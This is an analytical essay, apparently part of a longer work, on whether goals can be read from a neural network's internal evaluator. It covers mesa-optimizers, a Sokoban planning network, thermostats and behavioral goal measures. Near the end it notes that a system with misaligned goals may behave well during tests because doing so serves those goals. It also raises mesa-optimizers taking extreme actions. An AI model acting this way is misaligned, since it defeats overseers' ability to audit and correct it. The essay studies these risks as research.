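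Gozeten and colleagues trained each thought to match the average of the vectors for all the sums possible at that point, so the network had to keep every option until the last step. With four digits from 1 to 9, the network answered 98.9% correctly, compared with 92.6% for Coconut, 84.9% for written reasoning and 68.4% for answering at once. Vector length also mattered. With only 16 numbers per vector, training on all 16 sign combinations gave 55.3%, while training on the best eight gave 67.4%. The researchers chose those eight before training, by the size of their totals, so the network did not do the ranking.

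The last step comes closest to comparison in these experiments. Each partial sum leads to two possible totals, and the network has to output the best one overall. But like dynamic programming, it keeps the value of each option without the choices that produced it. For example, a thought contains −3 but not the two minus signs that led to it. It is also unclear whether the network ranks the totals. There are at most 495 different sets of four digits, and a network can answer two thirds of the problems without any thoughts, so it might rely partly on patterns in the digits.

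Other results on tasks with a best answer among many have the same limitation, because accuracy doesn't show how the network finds that answer. *MUX* (2026) reports better accuracy on the same task with a different training method, and attributes the gain to tracking several candidates in parallel. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) tests models on edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another. A transformer that runs its layers repeatedly solved 57.3% of those problems with two rounds and 90.7% with eight.

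Editing a thought would be more informative. In the example with 2, 1 and 4, researchers could remove −3 from the second thought, leaving −1, 1 and 3. The smallest non-negative total would then be −1 + 4 = 3, so a network that picks the best of the options in its thought should change its answer from 1 to 3. If they removed 3 instead, the answer should stay at 1.

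## Whether attributing a goal to an internal evaluator requires comparison

Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents turn out to search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct their goals. One way to do this would be to read an agent's goal from its internal evaluator, but it is unclear what kind of evaluator would justify this. One answer is that the evaluator has to compare futures, and the argument for it runs as follows:

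1. A system's goal is whatever its internal evaluator scores highly.
2. A score expresses a preference, and not merely a detected error, only if it ranks options that are not yet actual.
3. A system ranks such options only if it compares candidate futures.
4. So anyone who attributes a goal on the basis of an evaluator needs evidence of comparison.

If the argument is sound, we can't infer the Sokoban network's goal from the activations in its path channels until someone shows that those activations rank routes by their results.

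### A definition that requires search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) include a similar requirement in their definition of an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training a neural network is such a search, because the training algorithm looks for weights that earn a high reward or a low loss. If the trained network also runs such a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs is its mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify this criterion directly, so it can differ from the training reward.

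Behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't run a search, and its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger later described the definition as "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

A network that doesn't search therefore has no mesa-objective. This resembles the conclusion of the argument above, but it follows from a definition, so it can't show that goals require search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. They worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent one.

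One of their own examples suggests that comparison isn't necessary. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent might go to the red objects. A network that scored every destination by its redness would make this mistake, and so would one that planned a single path and revised it until it ended at something red.

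### High scores that are not the goal

An evaluator may have little influence on what a system does, so the system's goal is not always whatever its evaluator scores highly. The Sokoban network's value head tracks step penalties but plays no part in choosing a route. Someone who inferred the network's goal from the value head would wrongly expect the network to consistently prefer short routes. Leela's value head could mislead in a similar way, because Leela sometimes plays one move even though the value head rates the result of another move higher.

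Even an evaluator that controls the choice may score something highly because it is useful for something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on walking through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one maze a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key in every run. A good evaluator for this maze would score having the key highly, although the key is only useful for getting through the door.

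The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. In a third maze with two equally short paths, the agent collected a useless key from one of them in 67.3% of runs. These behavioral results don't show what the model scored internally, but they illustrate why a high score for "has the key" would be hard to interpret. The agent could be pursuing the key as a means to another goal, out of habit from other games with keys, or for its own sake, and only a change of situation would help tell these apart.

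### Goals that are met or unmet

The premise about preference contrasts ranking possible options with detecting an error, but a planner that refines a single plan does something in between. When a path in the Sokoban network meets a wall, the resulting negative activation marks a fault in a push the agent hasn't made yet. The network is evaluating a possible option without ranking it against another.

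We can write the criterion behind such a signal as a function of the plan $p$:

$$C(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the box's path reaches a target,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is enough for one ordinary kind of goal, such as catching the last train, which a traveler either meets or doesn't. Attributing $C$ to a planner also gives testable predictions. The planner should keep changing its path until the path reaches a target, then leave it alone, and start changing it again if something blocks it.

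A graded preference supports further predictions. Recall route A, which is worth 9.6, and route B, which has a reward of 15 and a step cost of 0.8. Suppose that B's reward becomes uncertain and arrives with probability $q$. A planner that maximizes expected reward should take B as long as

$$15q - 0.8 > 9.6,$$

which means that $q$ has to be above about 69%. Nothing in $C$ could tell us this figure, or even that the planner would take B when the reward is certain, because both routes reach a target.

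The difference also matters for safety. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a mesa-optimizer might take extreme actions to maximize its objective. That worry applies most clearly to a graded score that can always go higher, because a planner with a criterion like $C$ gains nothing by doing more once it has met the criterion. Such a planner can still do harm if its criterion is wrong, as with the agent that goes to red objects, or if it meets the right criterion in a harmful way.

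Comparison therefore seems necessary for attributing graded preferences on the basis of an evaluator. The argument does not extend to every goal, because a planner that only repairs its plan can have a goal that is either met or unmet.

### The thermostat objection

This weaker standard may be too easy to satisfy. A thermostat detects that a room is too cold and corrects it, so it also seems to have a goal that can be met or unmet. Finding a goal inside a network is not much of a discovery if it means no more than finding one inside a thermostat.

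In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. A control process follows a single course and has to steer well as it goes. Bottle caps barely count as controllers, while thermostats and plants are clearer examples. A guided missile may represent its objective in a model of the world, but if it steers by formulas rather than search, it lacks a goal in the mesa-optimizer sense. A chess program uses selection to control its play. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before they use selection this way, and that a controller without internal search could still be severely misaligned.

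A standard between the thermostat and the chess program would require that the criterion apply to predicted results and that the system be able to meet it by different means. An ordinary thermostat meets neither requirement, because it responds to the present temperature and can only switch the heater on or off. The Sokoban network meets both, because it plans a path, finds the fault before any box moves and plans another. A heating controller that predicts a cold night and chooses between two heaters might also meet both. That seems acceptable, because it shows only that having a goal in this sense comes in degrees.

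Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different test in *Discovering Agents*. They regard agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone converted a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

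By this test, the trained Sokoban network probably isn't an agent either. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally won't adapt after training, because its weights are frozen, although training would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects. If each push moved a box two squares, for example, the network's weights would still extend paths one square at a time. The test handles the thermostat case without requiring comparison, but it assigns the goal mainly to the training process, so it offers little help in finding a goal inside the finished network.

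### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Some systems examine options in turn and stop at the first one that is good enough. Suppose such a planner considers route A, which scores 9.6, before route B, which scores 14.2. With a pass mark of 9, it accepts A and never considers B. With a pass mark of 12, it rejects A and accepts B. In both cases it checks routes only against the pass mark, so it doesn't compare them in the strict sense.

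Its scores are nevertheless graded. A researcher who could adjust the pass mark would find that A fails when the mark is above 9.6 and B only when it is above 14.2, and could recover the full ranking this way. But the ranking would poorly predict what the planner does with a pass mark of 9, because it suggests that the planner will take B. "Find a plan worth at least 9" describes its goal better. To attribute a goal, we therefore need to know both the system's scores and how it uses them.

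Demski treats a filter that accepts some options and rejects others as the most basic form of selection, with a limited ability to optimize. Such a filter may also meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires a search for high-scoring options but not necessarily the highest-scoring one. If so, a mesa-optimizer has to search but doesn't have to compare two candidates.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

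Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. An earlier argument had presented transformers as mesa-optimizers because they perform linear regression on the examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider this hardly agentic. They count the Sokoban network, which acts in an environment, as an agentic mesa-optimizer because it has an internal planning process and what they regard as a learned value function.

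They describe this value function's indifference to plan length as a benign difference between what the network learned to value and what training rewarded. On their account, it is a small example of the mismatch Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

The insensitivity to length can also support the opposite conclusion. If the activations were values, the 13-against-7 test would mean that the network reversed its ranking of two unchanged outcomes because of how far it had got in planning them. A goal inferred from these activations would have to include the progress of the network's own computation, which would be strange for a goal in Sokoban.

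A defender of the claim could reply that the objective has only two values. Both routes take the box to a target, so both satisfy $C$, and the speed of drawing only breaks the tie. We would then expect indifference to length. This is the most plausible version of the claim, but it is much weaker. The network would be searching for any plan that passes a test, and the activation strengths that Taufeeque and colleagues compare to a value function would mostly reflect how the search proceeds.

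The network would also have to represent the test explicitly. The path channels are an unpromising place to look for it because the same activations hold the plan. A better place might be the eight channels that Taufeeque and colleagues label "entity", most of which mark the positions of targets. Researchers could mark an empty floor square as a target in these channels, repeating the edit at every tick so that the encoder doesn't undo it. If the network then planned a push to that square, its test would be something researchers can find and change. If it didn't, the test may be spread across the weights that start and stop paths, and it would be doubtful that the network represents an objective at all.

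### What each reading predicts

The three accounts of how the network settles on a route imply different goals. A game with red targets worth 1 point and blue targets worth 3 would help distinguish them. Suppose a level has one box, a red target 4 squares away and a blue target 8 squares away. Each step loses 0.1 points, and finishing at either target earns the same bonus. Before the bonus, red is worth 0.6 points and blue 2.2. If researchers swap the colors, the near target is worth 2.6 and the far one 0.2.

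| Reading | Goal it suggests | Near target red, far target blue | Colors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by reward | Finish with the most reward | Far | Near |
| First-to-finish selection | Get the box to a target by the first complete path | Near | Near |
| Single-plan refinement | Make the current path reach a target | Whichever the path first led toward | The same one |

Only the first goal includes a preference between the targets. The other two are either met or unmet, so the choice between targets depends on how the network builds its plans.

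A network trained on this game would probably learn some way to favor blue targets, but that wouldn't show that it compares paths. For instance, its encoder might draw the first six squares of any path from a blue target all at once. The blue path would then usually finish first, and a network that selected the first path to finish would seem to prefer higher rewards.

### Attributing goals from behavior

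On another view, none of this internal detail is needed to attribute a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a measure. For a single decision among $n$ options, they take a utility function $U$ and ask how well it predicts the system's choices $d$ in situations $s$, compared with guessing at random:

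$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \log\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}.$$

The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the system pursues $U$, so the measure doesn't assume that the system always acts perfectly. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. If it always goes toward the cheese, its score for wanting cheese is 0.69, the maximum for two options. The score is 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time and 0 if it chooses at random.

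The measure could distinguish some of the goals in the table without anyone examining the network's internals. Suppose the near target is worth more in half of the test levels and the far target is worth more in the other half. A network that always takes the near target would score 0.69 for nearness and 0 for reward, and a network that always takes the more valuable target would score 0 for nearness and 0.69 for reward. If the aim is to predict what a system will do, it is reasonable to say that the second network has reward as its goal, however it makes its choices. This approach also works for systems whose internals nobody understands.

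A thermostat would still count as goal-directed under this measure. If it always switched correctly, it would score the maximum of 0.69 for each decision to turn the heater on or off. Supporters of the behavioral view can accept this, since we can predict what a thermostat does by assuming its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees.

A harder problem is that the same behavior fits many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a tennis player who may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They argue that neither behavior nor internal probes can settle such questions in general, and that measures of goal-directedness only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. The Sokoban agent that tries to put two boxes on one target raises the same problem. Its goal may be for each box to reach a target, whatever the other boxes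 do, or it may be to fill every target, in which case it planned badly. Further tests can decide between two particular goals, but a finer distinction will always remain. For most purposes this is tolerable, because an attribution only has to be precise enough for the situations where we intend to rely on it.

Arghal and colleagues give two other reasons for examining a system's internals. A system may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability, and a system with misaligned goals may behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. The second possibility is far-fetched for a Sokoban network but serious for language models.

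Internal evidence can also show where an attribution based on behavior will fail. A network that compared red and blue targets by reward should choose blue even when it is almost 20 squares farther away, because it would take 20 extra steps to cancel the extra 2 points. The network with a six-square head start for blue would switch to red once blue was more than 6 squares farther away. If the distances to the two targets differed by less than 6 squares in every test level, the two networks would make the same choices and get the same score for pursuing reward. A researcher who had found the head start in the encoder's weights would know to try a level where blue was 10 squares farther away.
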